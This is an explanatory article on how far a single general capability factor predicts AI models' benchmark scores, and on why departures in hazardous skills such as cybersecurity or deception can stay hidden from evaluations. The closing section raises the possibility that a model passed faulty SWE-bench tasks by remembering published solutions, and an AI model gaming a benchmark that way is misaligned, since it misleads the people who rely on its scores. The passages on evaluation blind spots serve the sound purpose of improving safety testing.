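# Forecasting AI capabilities that depart from the general factor

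## What is the general factor, and what does it mean for a skill to depart from it?

The general factor is the single dimension that accounts for most of the shared variation in scores across different tests. Psychologists introduced the idea to describe people, and researchers now apply it to AI models, chiefly the large language models behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. They compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, such as chemistry exam questions or faults to repair in real software. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others, so a single number can largely predict a model's score on a test it has never taken. Some skills depart from the general factor, meaning that models are better or worse at them than that number predicts. The most worrying cases are dangerous skills, such as breaking into computer systems or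 deceiving people.

### School marks and benchmark scores

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman published measurements of boys at a preparatory school. He had their examination ranks in classics, French, English and mathematics, a ranking of their musical talent, and a test of how small a difference in pitch they could hear. He calculated the correlation between each pair of measures, a number between −1 and 1 that is positive when people who rank high on one tend to rank high on the other. All fifteen correlations were positive. The correlation was 0.83 between classics and French, 0.45 between mathematics and pitch, and 0.40 between pitch and musical talent, the lowest pair.

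Spearman concluded that every test drew to some degree on one common function, plus something specific to that test. After correcting for measurement error, he estimated the ratio of the common part to the specific part at 99 to 1 for classics, 74 to 26 for mathematics, 49 to 51 for music and 19 to 81 for judging weights. These ratios are somewhat suspect, because the main table rests on 22 boys and the same method of correction elsewhere gave him correlations of 1.01 and 1.04, which are impossible. The positive correlations between tests have held up much better. Krakauer (2026) notes in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that psychologists have replicated them across many sets of tests and populations.

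The same pattern appears with models in place of pupils and benchmarks in place of school subjects. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a large database of benchmark results, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, a surprisingly small drop. Krakauer compared eight well-known benchmarks, covering areas including general knowledge, common sense, arithmetic and programming, and found that all 28 pairwise correlations were positive, with a mean of 0.82.

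Benchmark scores can correlate simply because models improve every year. If a sample includes a model from 2019 and one from 2025, the later one will score higher on nearly everything, which makes any two benchmarks look related. Epoch AI gives this warning about its own figures. Krakauer tried to remove the effect by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and correlating the residuals. Across five benchmarks and 19 models, the mean correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and all ten pairs stayed positively correlated. The sample is small, but on this evidence improvement over time explains only a modest part of the correlation.

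The general factor may also reflect model size. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in such analyses is largely a proxy for a model's number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Larger models score higher on most tests. This problem has no close equivalent in schoolboys' test scores, which is one reason to be careful when applying psychologists' terms to machines.

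The correlations can't show whether a single ability exists inside the models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two worlds that would produce nearly the same scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and all a developer can do is raise it. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each needs its own work, but developers invest in all of them at once because customers want them all. Departures from the general factor come much more easily in the contingent world, because a developer can invest heavily in one skill and neglect another.

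### Getting one number out of many scores

Principal component analysis is the older of two common methods. The analyst starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and puts the columns on a comparable scale. The analyst then finds a weight for each benchmark so that the weighted sum of a model's scores varies as much as possible from model to model. This weighted sum is the first principal component. It captures little of the variation in scores if the benchmarks have little in common, and it is close to a plain average if they all rise and fall together.

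Epoch AI found roughly this when it ran the analysis on its own data. The main weights were all positive and fairly close together: 0.30 for GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), 0.23 for SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software), and 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath (advanced mathematics problems). How much of the difference between models this one component explains depends on the benchmarks and models in the sample.

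Principal component analysis needs a complete table, and the table for AI is mostly holes. Few people run an old model on a new benchmark, or a new model on a benchmark that became too easy years ago. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which fills about a fifth of the cells. They therefore used a formula that can place two models on one scale even if the two have no benchmark in common:

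score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. The logistic function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The expected score is 50% when capability equals difficulty, and it rises with capability. Capability and difficulty share a scale, much as chess puzzles can be rated on the same scale as the people who solve them.

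The slope determines how quickly the score rises as capability increases. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08. As a model's capability goes from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI and from 39% to 59% on WeirdML. ARC-AGI therefore separates models of similar strength more sharply than WeirdML does, but over a much shorter stretch of the scale.

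Nobody observes C, D or α directly. A computer estimates them together by finding the values that best reproduce the scores in the table. Someone still has to choose the zero point and the unit, because the scores alone do not fix them. Adding ten to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does halving them all and doubling the slopes. For the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), its regularly updated version of the measure, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places every other model relative to those two. Epoch AI's *FAQ* compares the index to an IQ test and explains that only differences between scores are meaningful, and that in theory a ten-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

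Ho and colleagues say that one number cannot fully describe what a model can do. They used a single number for simplicity, to see how useful it would be.

### The residual

The formula predicts a score for every model on every benchmark, and some of these predictions are wrong. The residual is a model's actual score on a skill minus the score predicted from its general capability.

Suppose a benchmark has difficulty 150 and slope 0.1, and a model has a general capability of 155. Then α(C − D) is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, and σ(0.5) is 0.62, so the model's predicted score is 62%. If it actually scores 78%, the residual is 16 percentage points.

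We can also express the same surprise on the capability scale by solving the formula for the capability at which a model would normally score 78% on this benchmark. The natural logarithm of 0.78/0.22 is 1.27. Dividing by the slope gives 12.7, and adding the difficulty gives 162.7. On this benchmark, the model therefore performs like a model at about 163, which is about 8 scale points above its general level.

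Both units are useful, because a lead of 8 scale points does not always equal 16 percentage points. On an easier benchmark, with difficulty 125 and the same slope, the same model's predicted score is 95%, and 8 extra points of capability raise it only to 98%. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so near the ceiling that it no longer separates them. Real leads in capability then barely change the score, and a few lucky answers translate into what looks like a big lead in capability.

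A spike is a positive residual that is too large and too consistent to be measurement error, so a single score of 78% would not establish one.

### Three things people call a departure

The worked example shows a model that is unusually good at one skill for its level. Spearman noted a similar case in a footnote to his table, where the best musician in the school was far from the top intellectually. This did not trouble him, and he wrote of correlation that "so far from excluding deviations, it proclaims them". Ho and colleagues found such deviations in AI models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat its predicted score on SWE-bench Verified, while Gemini 2.0 Flash fell short. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

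Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares models' general capability with their domain scores, which are capability estimates fitted only to benchmarks from one field. Most generations of Claude scored above their general level in software engineering and below it in mathematics, though the gap in mathematics had narrowed to within a point for Opus 4.6 and 4.7. These differences are relative to other models, so Claude's strength in software means that it does better there than other developers' models of similar general capability.

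People also speak of a departure when a skill jumps ahead of its own past trend. For example, if the best models have been gaining 10 scale points a year on a hacking test, a release that gains 20 at once departs from the trend. But if the model's general capability also rose by 20 points, its residual is zero, and anyone who knew the general score would have predicted the hacking score correctly. General capability does not seem to improve at a constant rate. Ho and colleagues estimate that the rate of improvement among the leading models nearly doubled in the spring of 2024, although their method also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that contained none. When a new model makes headlines for one skill, as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did for cybersecurity in 2026, it is therefore useful to check whether its other skills improved by a similar amount.

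In the last sense, a skill departs from the general factor if it depends on that factor only weakly, whichever model has the skill. A benchmark's loading is how strongly its scores depend on a given underlying factor. Among the children Spearman studied, judging weights had a low loading on the general factor and classics a very high one. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) models each benchmark answer as reflecting the general factor multiplied by one loading, plus a factor specific to that benchmark multiplied by another, plus noise. The researchers tested this on more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard. On answers held back from the fitting, a version with only a general factor ranked a correct answer above a wrong one about 90% of the time. Adding the benchmark-specific factors raised this to 95%. A version with separate factors and no general one also reached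 95%, but it reproduced the correlations in the data less well, so both kinds of factor seem worth including.

Popular benchmarks rarely have low loadings on the general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyses 156 models on ten popular benchmarks and reports a loading above 0.76 for each. The paper treats this as a weakness of the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing. That is a better reading than taking the high loadings as good news for forecasting, because a skill that none of the ten covers could still have a low loading.

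A low loading also changes what a residual means. The 16-point residual in the worked example is ordinary scatter if models routinely land 15 points above or below the line on that skill, but it needs explaining if they usually land within 3 points. When a skill is only loosely connected to the general factor, there may be no exceptional model to find, because the general score predicts that skill poorly for every model.

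### Why the direction matters

Positive residuals are most serious for hazardous capabilities, which are skills that could cause severe harm if someone misused them or if the model itself exercised them. A model that writes better verse than its ECI implies, by contrast, harms no one. Suppose a developer estimates a hazardous skill from general capability. If the estimate is too high, the result is some unnecessary testing and perhaps some unnecessary restrictions. An estimate that is too low is worse, because the developer may release the model with safeguards meant for a weaker one.

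Even the modest lead in the worked example would be worth knowing about. According to Epoch AI, when the index launched, a gain of 5 ECI points roughly corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon. The time horizon is the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. At that rate, 8 points corresponds to tasks about three times as long. This relation held for general capability and may not hold for a particular hazardous skill, so it gives only a sense of scale.

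Epoch AI points out that a highly specialised model may receive a low general score (ECI) despite being very capable within its own field. A rule that sent only high-scoring models for hazardous-capability testing would leave such a model untested.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

All of this concerns capability rather than propensity, which is how often a model does something when it could. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction informally in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, describing capabilities as what a subject can do and propensities as what it tends to do.

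The two also behave differently in the mathematics. With the logistic formula, more capability never lowers the expected score. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, argue that a propensity can be too weak or too strong. Their example is a choice between a certain $10, an even chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. A reckless chooser goes for the $500 and a timid one takes the $10, and both pass up the $30 gamble, which is worth most on average. So they multiply two logistic curves, one rising and one falling:

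P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the propensity, l and u are the lower and upper limits of the range that suits the task, and a sets how sharp those limits are. The curve is shaped like a hill, and A scales its peak to 1. If the upper limit goes to infinity, the falling side of the hill disappears, which leaves the ordinary capability formula.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used prompts to push six families of models towards one extreme or the other on four traits: a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and a habit of answering beyond one's knowledge. They tested the models on easy questions so that lack of ability would not affect the results. Propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on other tasks, and capability and propensity together predicted results better than either alone. It is still unknown whether the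 method works as well for more serious traits, such as a tendency to deceive.

The distinction between ability and tendency matters when a hazardous skill shows a residual. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues observe that a model with strong communication skills and little tendency to manipulate is less likely to succeed at persuasion tasks. Its low score would look like a lack of ability. Evaluators try to avoid this mistake through elicitation, which means using prompts, tools, a computing budget or extra training to bring out a model's best performance.

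A rate of bad behaviour is even harder to interpret, because it depends on both how often a model tries and how often it succeeds. Suppose two models each deceive a user successfully in 5% of conversations. The first tries in 50% of its conversations and succeeds in 10% of those attempts, while the second tries in 5% and always succeeds. The second is a far more capable deceiver, and if later training made it try as often as the first, its rate would rise from 5% to 50% without any gain in skill.

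## How much of the difference between models does the general factor explain?

Researchers estimate that the general factor explains from about half to more than nine-tenths of the variance in models' benchmark scores, depending on which models and benchmarks they include. They usually rescale each benchmark so that its scores have a variance of 1 across models, which gives ten benchmarks a total variance of 10. If the general factor accounts for 7.5 of that, it explains 75% of the differences between models.

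Even if the general factor explains 75% of the variance in scores, the residuals on a typical benchmark are half as spread out as the scores, because spread is the square root of variance and the square root of a quarter is a half. If the scores have a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 20 percentage points, the residuals have one of 10 points. This would be about 6 points if the factor explained 90% of the variance, and about 14 if it explained half. Some of this remainder is measurement error, and some is real departure from the general factor.

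### How many factors are there?

The first two studies seemed to disagree. In 2023, Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 language models and found three factors, which they labelled comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. In 2024, Ilić and Gignac took 591 models from a public leaderboard and tried to sort 12 benchmarks into the broad abilities that psychologists distinguish in people, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge. That scheme did not fit, and they ended up with one main factor shared by all the benchmarks, plus a smaller one for reading, writing and specialist knowledge.

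The conflict was smaller than it sounds. According to Kearns, the three-factor model scored 0.70 on a standard index of fit, below the conventional minimum of 0.90. Burnell and colleagues had expected a poor fit with so few AI models. The three factors were also correlated, with comprehension correlating at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling. We would expect such correlations if a general factor lay behind the three.

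The number of factors also depends heavily on the rule for deciding which components to keep. Kaiser's rule keeps every component with a variance above 1, the variance of a single benchmark. Parallel analysis is stricter and keeps only the components that are larger than those produced by random tables of the same shape as the real one. In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) applied Kaiser's rule to 60 models and 44 tasks, and also required the factors to jointly explain 85% of the variance. They found eight factors, including long-document comprehension and social and ethical judgement, but do not claim that eight is the only correct number.

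Parallel analysis also finds different numbers of factors in different samples. It kept one factor for the 156 models in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, and five when Kearns applied it to 4,395 models on 19 reasoning tasks. With thousands of models, chance produces only tiny components, so even quite small real ones pass the test. The largest of Kearns's five components still accounted for 11.7 of the 19 units of variance, or roughly 60%. The size of the first factor is therefore more useful to compare between studies than the number of factors kept.

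### From a half to nine-tenths

The lowest estimate comes from Epoch AI's principal component analysis, which used only benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. Epoch AI filled in missing scores by averaging those of the five most similar models.

*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) collects 2,604 public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which is 23% of the possible total. To measure how much of the variance the first component explains, it uses blocks of the table with no missing scores instead of filling the gaps. The first component explained 90% of the variance in a block of 4 benchmarks and 42 models, 78% in a block of 7 benchmarks and 11 models, and 90% in a block of 13 benchmarks and 6 models. The last figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because six models can differ along at most five dimensions, however many benchmarks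 are used.

The highest estimate is for cybersecurity alone. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports that one component explains 95% of the variance among ten models on 23 cybersecurity tasks, and that no other component passes parallel analysis. This suggests that a single number could summarize a model's cybersecurity performance with little loss. But because all the tasks are in cybersecurity, the result doesn't show whether the component is general capability, a separate ability in security work, or a mixture.

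| Study | Models | Benchmarks or tasks | Variance explained by the first factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Those created since 2023 | About 50% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | About 60% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | 6 to 42 | 4 to 13 | 78% to 90% |
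| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* | 10 | 23, all in cybersecurity | 95% |

The studies with the highest shares tend to have few models or a narrow choice of tasks. Epoch AI's tasks range from graduate science questions to computer-aided design and video games, so a lower figure is not surprising. For comparison, Krakauer notes that the first component of human test scores typically explains 40–60% of the variance.

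Ho and colleagues used a slightly different measure, R², which is the share of the variation in each benchmark's scores that their one-number formula accounts for. It averaged 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. The formula fitted some benchmarks less well, including SWE-bench Verified and GeoBench, where Claude and Gemini models deviated from its predictions in opposite directions. The formula had been fitted to these same scores, so the averages measure how well one number summarises existing data, which is easier than forecasting new scores.

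Predicting scores that the formula has never seen is a harder test. Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them from the rest. Their chosen method had a median error of 4.6 percentage points, which is close to the best achievable, since changing the testing software alone can move a score by more than 5 points. But they report medians because a few large misses would dominate an average. Those large misses are what anyone looking for spikes wants to find, and a low median error is no evidence that they are rare enough to ignore.

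### The second dimension, or "Claudiness"

Epoch AI's second component is much smaller than the first, and its significance is borderline under parallel analysis. Its largest positive weights are on The Agent Company (simulated office work, 0.42) and OSWorld (operating a computer, 0.35), which are agentic benchmarks, where a model carries out a task over many steps. It has negative weights on video questions (−0.35), a test of visual physics (−0.28) and the hardest tier of FrontierMath (−0.26). A model with a high value on this component is better at agentic work, and worse at vision and advanced mathematics, than its general capability would suggest.

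The five models with the highest values were all versions of Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch AI therefore called the component "Claudiness". The analysis used only scores, without information about who made each model, which makes the grouping more convincing than the borderline statistics would be alone.

Other researchers have found a second component that partly resembles Epoch AI's. In Krakauer's five benchmarks, it explains 7% of the variance and separates school arithmetic and short programming tasks from competition mathematics and graduate-level science. In Zeng and Papailiopoulos's larger table, long documents and coding are at one end, along with several Claude models, and competition mathematics and agentic web search are at the other. In all three analyses, advanced mathematics is at the opposite end from more practical work. Agentic tasks are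 at Claude's end in Epoch AI's data, but agentic web search is at the opposite end from Claude in Zeng and Papailiopoulos's.

CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, is also among the five benchmarks at the mathematical end of the component in Zeng and Papailiopoulos's analysis. This is weak evidence that hacking belongs to a dimension of its own, because the component may partly separate new benchmarks from old ones. Two of the other four benchmarks are mathematics contests held in 2026, on which few older models are likely to have scores, while the coding end includes much older tests. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also calculated the component after filling in the missing three-quarters of the table, which makes it less reliable than the figures from their complete blocks.

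Still, the second factor helps with prediction. Predictions of hidden scores were most accurate with two factors, and adding a third made them worse.

### One general factor plus specific ones

A second component can describe what the general factor misses, and so can a bifactor model, which combines a general factor with a specific factor for each benchmark. The specific factors are uncorrelated with the general factor and with one another, so a spike would show up as an unusually high value on one of them.

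Hardy and colleagues compared this structure with five others, using individual answers on six benchmarks. They judged each structure by its RMSEA and by how often it ranked a correct answer above a wrong one among answers left out of the fitting. RMSEA measures how badly a structure reproduces the correlations between answers, and social scientists usually call values up to 0.06 excellent and up to 0.10 acceptable.

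| Structure | Assumption | RMSEA (lower is better) | Correct rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent factors | Each benchmark has its own unrelated ability | 0.09 | 95% |
| One general factor | A single ability explains everything shared | 0.06 | 90% |
| Hierarchy | A general factor drives six benchmark abilities | 0.05 | 94% |
| Correlated factors | Six abilities correlate in any pattern | 0.05 | 73% |
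| Bifactor | A general factor sits beside six unrelated specific ones | 0.05 | 95% |
| Correlated bifactor | As above, but the specific factors may correlate | 0.04 | 77% |

The correlated bifactor model fits the correlations best but predicts new answers poorly, a sign that it has fitted noise. The bifactor model does well on both measures, and its lead over the single-factor model suggests that one number doesn't capture all the real structure in these answers. The hierarchical model does nearly as well, so we can hardly tell from the data whether general capability works through narrower abilities or alongside them.

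It is less clear that the specific factors are skills. When Hardy and colleagues randomly shuffled questions between benchmarks, the more flexible structures could still fit well. Some answers also remained correlated under all six structures. A specific factor may therefore reflect something like a shared question format, so a high value on it is weaker evidence of a special talent than the factor's name suggests.

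### Four abilities instead of one

A 2026 extension of the ECI scores every model on four abilities. Each benchmark has a loading on all four. The extension weights a model's abilities by these loadings, adds them up, and applies the same logistic curve as the single-ability version. The formula also accounts for guessing, so the expected score on a four-option exam is at least 25%.

The first ability covers abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI. The second covers scientific knowledge and reasoning, including ordinary graduate-level science questions and tests of hazardous biological and chemical knowledge. The third covers long agentic tasks, and the last mostly covers older question-answering tests that are now close to saturation.

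When researchers left out each score in turn and predicted it from the others, the predictions were much better with four abilities than with one. The advantage was about 1,000 on the standard measure for such comparisons, with an uncertainty of 33. Some of it probably arises because the data, unusually, also include human test-takers. People find the abstract puzzles easy and the graduate science questions very hard, while many models show the reverse, and a single number can't represent both patterns. The advantage could be much smaller if models were compared only with one another.

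The choice of these four abilities is also rather uncertain. Only 6% of the table is filled in, and without further assumptions repeated runs produced different sets of abilities. The researchers had to assume that experts do at least as well as average people on every ability, and that new releases in a model family usually improve on old ones. Even then, four runs out of ten placed some of the human groups differently. The result is good evidence that one number is too few to describe a model's abilities, but it doesn't establish that these four are the natural divisions of machine ability.

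### Is the general factor getting weaker?

Krakauer argues that the general factor now explains less of the difference between models than it used to. He divided models into four periods and measured how much of the variation the first component explained in each, using the same four benchmarks of general knowledge, arithmetic, mathematics and programming. The share was 79% up to February 2023, 92% from then until March 2024, and 80% from April to September 2024. It then fell to 64% with the arrival of reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, that work through long chains of thought before they answer. In his account, developers first followed the same approach of building larger models and using more data, and then began to specialise.

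The samples are tiny, with three, eight, seven and four models in the four periods. Four models can differ along three dimensions at most, so the first component must explain at least a third of the variance even if there is no general factor, and one unusual model can greatly change that share. Krakauer could not run parallel analysis on the last period and describes its apparent second factor as suggestive. In the seven analyses where the test was possible, no second factor passed it.

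The evidence for the earlier decline is slightly stronger. With a fifth benchmark and seven models in each period, the share fell from 92% to 77% between the second and third periods. Krakauer attributes this to real divergence between models, but saturation could also explain it, because the average score on these benchmarks rose from 59% to 80% over the same time. Near the ceiling, random error and flawed questions account for more of the differences between scores, so correlations fall even if the underlying abilities are as closely related as before.

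In Zeng and Papailiopoulos's May 2026 table, which consists mainly of recent models, the first component still explains 78–90% of the variance in the complete blocks. These blocks use different benchmarks, so the figures are not directly comparable with Krakauer's. They are nevertheless hard to reconcile with a steep decline in the general factor since 2024, though a modest decline is plausible.

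Krakauer also argues that skills trade off against one another once the general factor is accounted for. After he removed the first component from the five benchmarks, seven of the ten correlations between residuals were negative, with a mean of −0.24. Most of this negative correlation comes from arithmetic rather than specialisation. The five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the component, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's average score, and each model's residuals must then add up to about zero. Five quantities with equal variance that always add up to zero have an average correlation of exactly −0.25.

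The negative average would therefore appear even if no skill came at the expense of any other. The pattern of the correlations is more informative. Competition mathematics and graduate science still had a positive correlation of 0.59, and arithmetic and programming had one of 0.53, which supports the existence of narrower groups of related skills. For the same reason that the average is negative, a developer's models that are relatively strong in one field will always be relatively weak in some other, even if neither skill came at the other's expense.

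### What makes the factor look stronger than it is

The simplest cause of the first component's large share is that the models were released over several years. When Krakauer removed the improvement over time, that share fell from 90% to 77%. One benchmark in Epoch AI's collection covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings could more easily differ from those on other tests. Across the collection, the benchmarks' rank correlations with the ECI have a median of 0.90 and a minimum of 0.46.

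The lower shares are usually the relevant ones for safety. A developer that wants to know whether a new model is unusually good at hacking compares it with its contemporaries, and being able to use the general factor to distinguish it from a model released in 2019 doesn't help with that comparison.

Model size has a similar effect. Kearns estimated how each of the 19 tasks depended on the number of parameters and then analysed what was left. The average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the variance of the largest component fell from 11.7 to 9.3. Most of the component remained, which counts against Kearns's view that the general factor is largely a proxy for size. However, parameter count is a crude measure of how much training a model has received. Hardy and colleagues found that the general factor rises reliably with size, while most of the benchmark-specific factors barely change.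 If that holds more widely, knowing that the next model will be larger helps to predict its general capability but is little help in predicting its residuals.

Developers also train their models on much the same text from the internet. Few models therefore learn a lot of chemistry and almost no law, so models differ mainly in how much they have learned overall. A general factor would then appear whether or not chemistry and law draw on a common ability. Developers strengthen it further by working on all the well-known benchmarks at once.

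Finally, the largest samples contain less information than their size suggests, because many of the models on public leaderboards are fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of a small number of originals. Hardy and colleagues warn that treating these models as independent makes the results look more precise than they are and biases the estimated factor structure towards the most popular model families.

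### What hides departures

An analysis of benchmark scores cannot detect an ability if no benchmark tests it, or if the models in the sample barely differ on it, a point that *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) makes formally. Most of the scores that Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected are for mathematics, coding, agentic tasks and general knowledge. Such collections include few tests of hazardous skills.

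Even one good test of a hazardous skill may not be enough. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* uses a common threshold for deciding whether a component is larger than chance would produce:

threshold = (1 + √(k/n))²

Here k is the number of benchmarks and n is the number of models. With 20 benchmarks and 80 models, the threshold is (1 + 0.5)², or 2.25, so a component must have more variance than two benchmarks combined to count as a factor. Suppose one of the 20 is a hacking test whose scores are completely unrelated to the other 19. It forms a component with a variance of 1, and the analyst discards it as noise. The threshold is above 1 for any number of models, so a skill measured by only one benchmark can never qualify, however far it departs from general capability. Three closely related hacking tests could qualify, because they would form a single component with a variance of almost 3.

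Popular benchmarks already miss at least one skill, solving visual pattern puzzles. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* found a single factor behind ten of these benchmarks, and also tested up to ten models on visual pattern puzzles from a human intelligence test. The models' puzzle scores had a correlation of only 0.09 with their average on standard benchmarks. With so few models, the true correlation could be considerably higher, but the ten benchmarks alone gave no reason to suspect a weak one.

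Missing scores hide departures more directly. Analysts usually fill gaps in the table from the general pattern or from similar models, so a model that has never been tested on hacking gets roughly the hacking score its other results predict. Its residual is therefore close to zero, and in the completed table it looks the same as a model whose hacking skill really is in line with its other results.

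## How can a real departure be told from measurement error?

To find a departure, an analyst estimates a model's capability from tests in a single field and again from tests of all kinds, then compares the two estimates. Epoch AI publishes such pairs of estimates for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. The harder part is ruling out causes other than ability for a difference between them.

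### Scoring a model on one field

The method in Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* starts from the general fit, which gives every benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. To calculate a model's Math ECI, Epoch AI keeps those two numbers for each mathematics benchmark and estimates only the model's capability C again. A computer looks for the value of C that brings the model's predicted mathematics scores closest to its actual ones, by minimising

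Σ [σ(α(C − D)) − actual score]²

where the sum runs over the mathematics benchmarks that the model has taken. Epoch AI also adds a small penalty on large values, which makes the fitting easier.

Suppose a model scores 73% and 50% on two mathematics benchmarks with difficulties of 150 and 160, both with a slope of 0.1. A capability of 160 reproduces both scores, so the model's Math ECI is 160. If its general ECI is 155, the general fit predicts only 62% and 38%. Epoch AI interprets such a pair of ECIs to mean that the model does as well in mathematics as expected of a model with a general ECI of 160, but less well on other benchmarks.

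The real gap is a little wider than 5 points, because the mathematics benchmarks also count towards the general score. If they made up a quarter of that score, the model's level on everything else would be about 153, nearly 7 points below its level in mathematics.

Epoch AI then uses bootstrapping to estimate how much the result depends on which benchmarks happened to be available. It takes about 1,000 plausible sets of difficulties and slopes from the general fit. For each set, it makes ten new lists of the model's mathematics scores by drawing at random from the real list, so some scores repeat and others drop out. It refits the capability on each list, which gives about 10,000 values, and the middle 90% form the interval.

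This interval is less reliable when a field has few benchmarks. Epoch AI requires only two on which the model scores between 5% and 95%. With two benchmarks, a quarter of the resampled lists contain only the first and another quarter only the second, so the interval mostly reflects how much the two benchmarks' estimates of the model's ability differ. If those estimates agree by chance, the interval will be too narrow. Bootstrapping also can't detect an error that affects every benchmark in a field the same way.

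### Why cybersecurity needs its own fit

The general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so it has no difficulties and slopes to keep for them. Epoch AI therefore adds 34 cybersecurity benchmarks to the table and fits everything again. Models with scores on both kinds of benchmark connect the new benchmarks to the general scale. Epoch AI then refits each model's capability on the cybersecurity benchmarks alone, as it does for mathematics, and shows this Cyber ECI beside the published general score.

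According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the general index used 41 benchmarks, so the 34 new ones make up a large part of the joint table. The capability that determines the new benchmarks' difficulties is therefore partly cybersecurity capability, which probably makes departures look slightly smaller than they are.

The 34 are also far from independent. They come from about fifteen sets of tests, which Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes individually. The 34 seem to include, as separate entries, the four difficulty tiers of one set from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and each of 15 simulated networks that OpenAI uses internally. Epoch AI takes the results on those networks from OpenAI's own reports, so they help little in estimating the ability of a Claude or Gemini model.

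Some models, including an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, have a Cyber ECI but too few other scores to estimate a general ECI, so nobody can calculate their residual, however well they do at hacking.

### Why a fast-moving field looks ordinary

A domain score can reveal an unusual model or a one-off jump, but it can't show that all models are steadily improving faster in one field than in others. Suppose scores on a hacking test rise from 20% to 80% while general capability rises by 10 points. The fitted slope for the test is then about 0.28. If general capability had risen by 20 points over the same range of test scores, the slope would have been about 0.14. In both cases, a typical model's domain score rises exactly as much as its general score, because the slope already accounts for the difference in pace.

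Epoch AI also rescales each field's results so that its two reference models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, keep their general scores, and it warns against using the results to compare long-term progress between fields. This rescaling hides any departure by GPT-5 from its general score. If GPT-5 were unusually good at mathematics, the rescaling would lower the Math ECI of models near its level and make them look weak in that field.

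To tell whether a whole field is speeding up, researchers need a unit that doesn't come from the fit. AISI uses the length of cybersecurity tasks that models can complete. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with every 8 months in its November 2025 estimate. These figures show that progress in cybersecurity is faster than AISI had thought, but they would show a departure from the general factor only if task lengths in other fields had grown more slowly over the same period.

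### Saturated and faulty tests

Benchmark saturation mostly hides departures. Many of the first benchmarks used to compare Claude Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were close to their ceilings, and some observers concluded that the two models were about equally good at hacking. Epoch AI found a clear gap after harder benchmarks came out. Part of the confusion also arose because some testers had used an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview rather than the stronger version that Anthropic gave to its partners.

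Saturation can also create false departures. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, going from 50% to 51% corresponds to a gain of 0.4 points on the capability scale, while going from 97% to 98% corresponds to about 4. Epoch AI's method reduces this problem because it minimises errors in scores rather than in capability, so a benchmark near its ceiling has little influence compared with harder ones.

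A benchmark's true ceiling may be well below 100% if some of its tasks are faulty. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review by engineers of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model did not solve them consistently. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, mostly tests that reject correct solutions or check for requirements missing from the task description. That is about 82 tasks, so a model that solved every other task and none of these would score about 84%.

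However, Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 95%, which it could do only by passing at least 57 of the faulty tasks. A strong model may sometimes guess an unstated requirement, but it may also remember the published solution.

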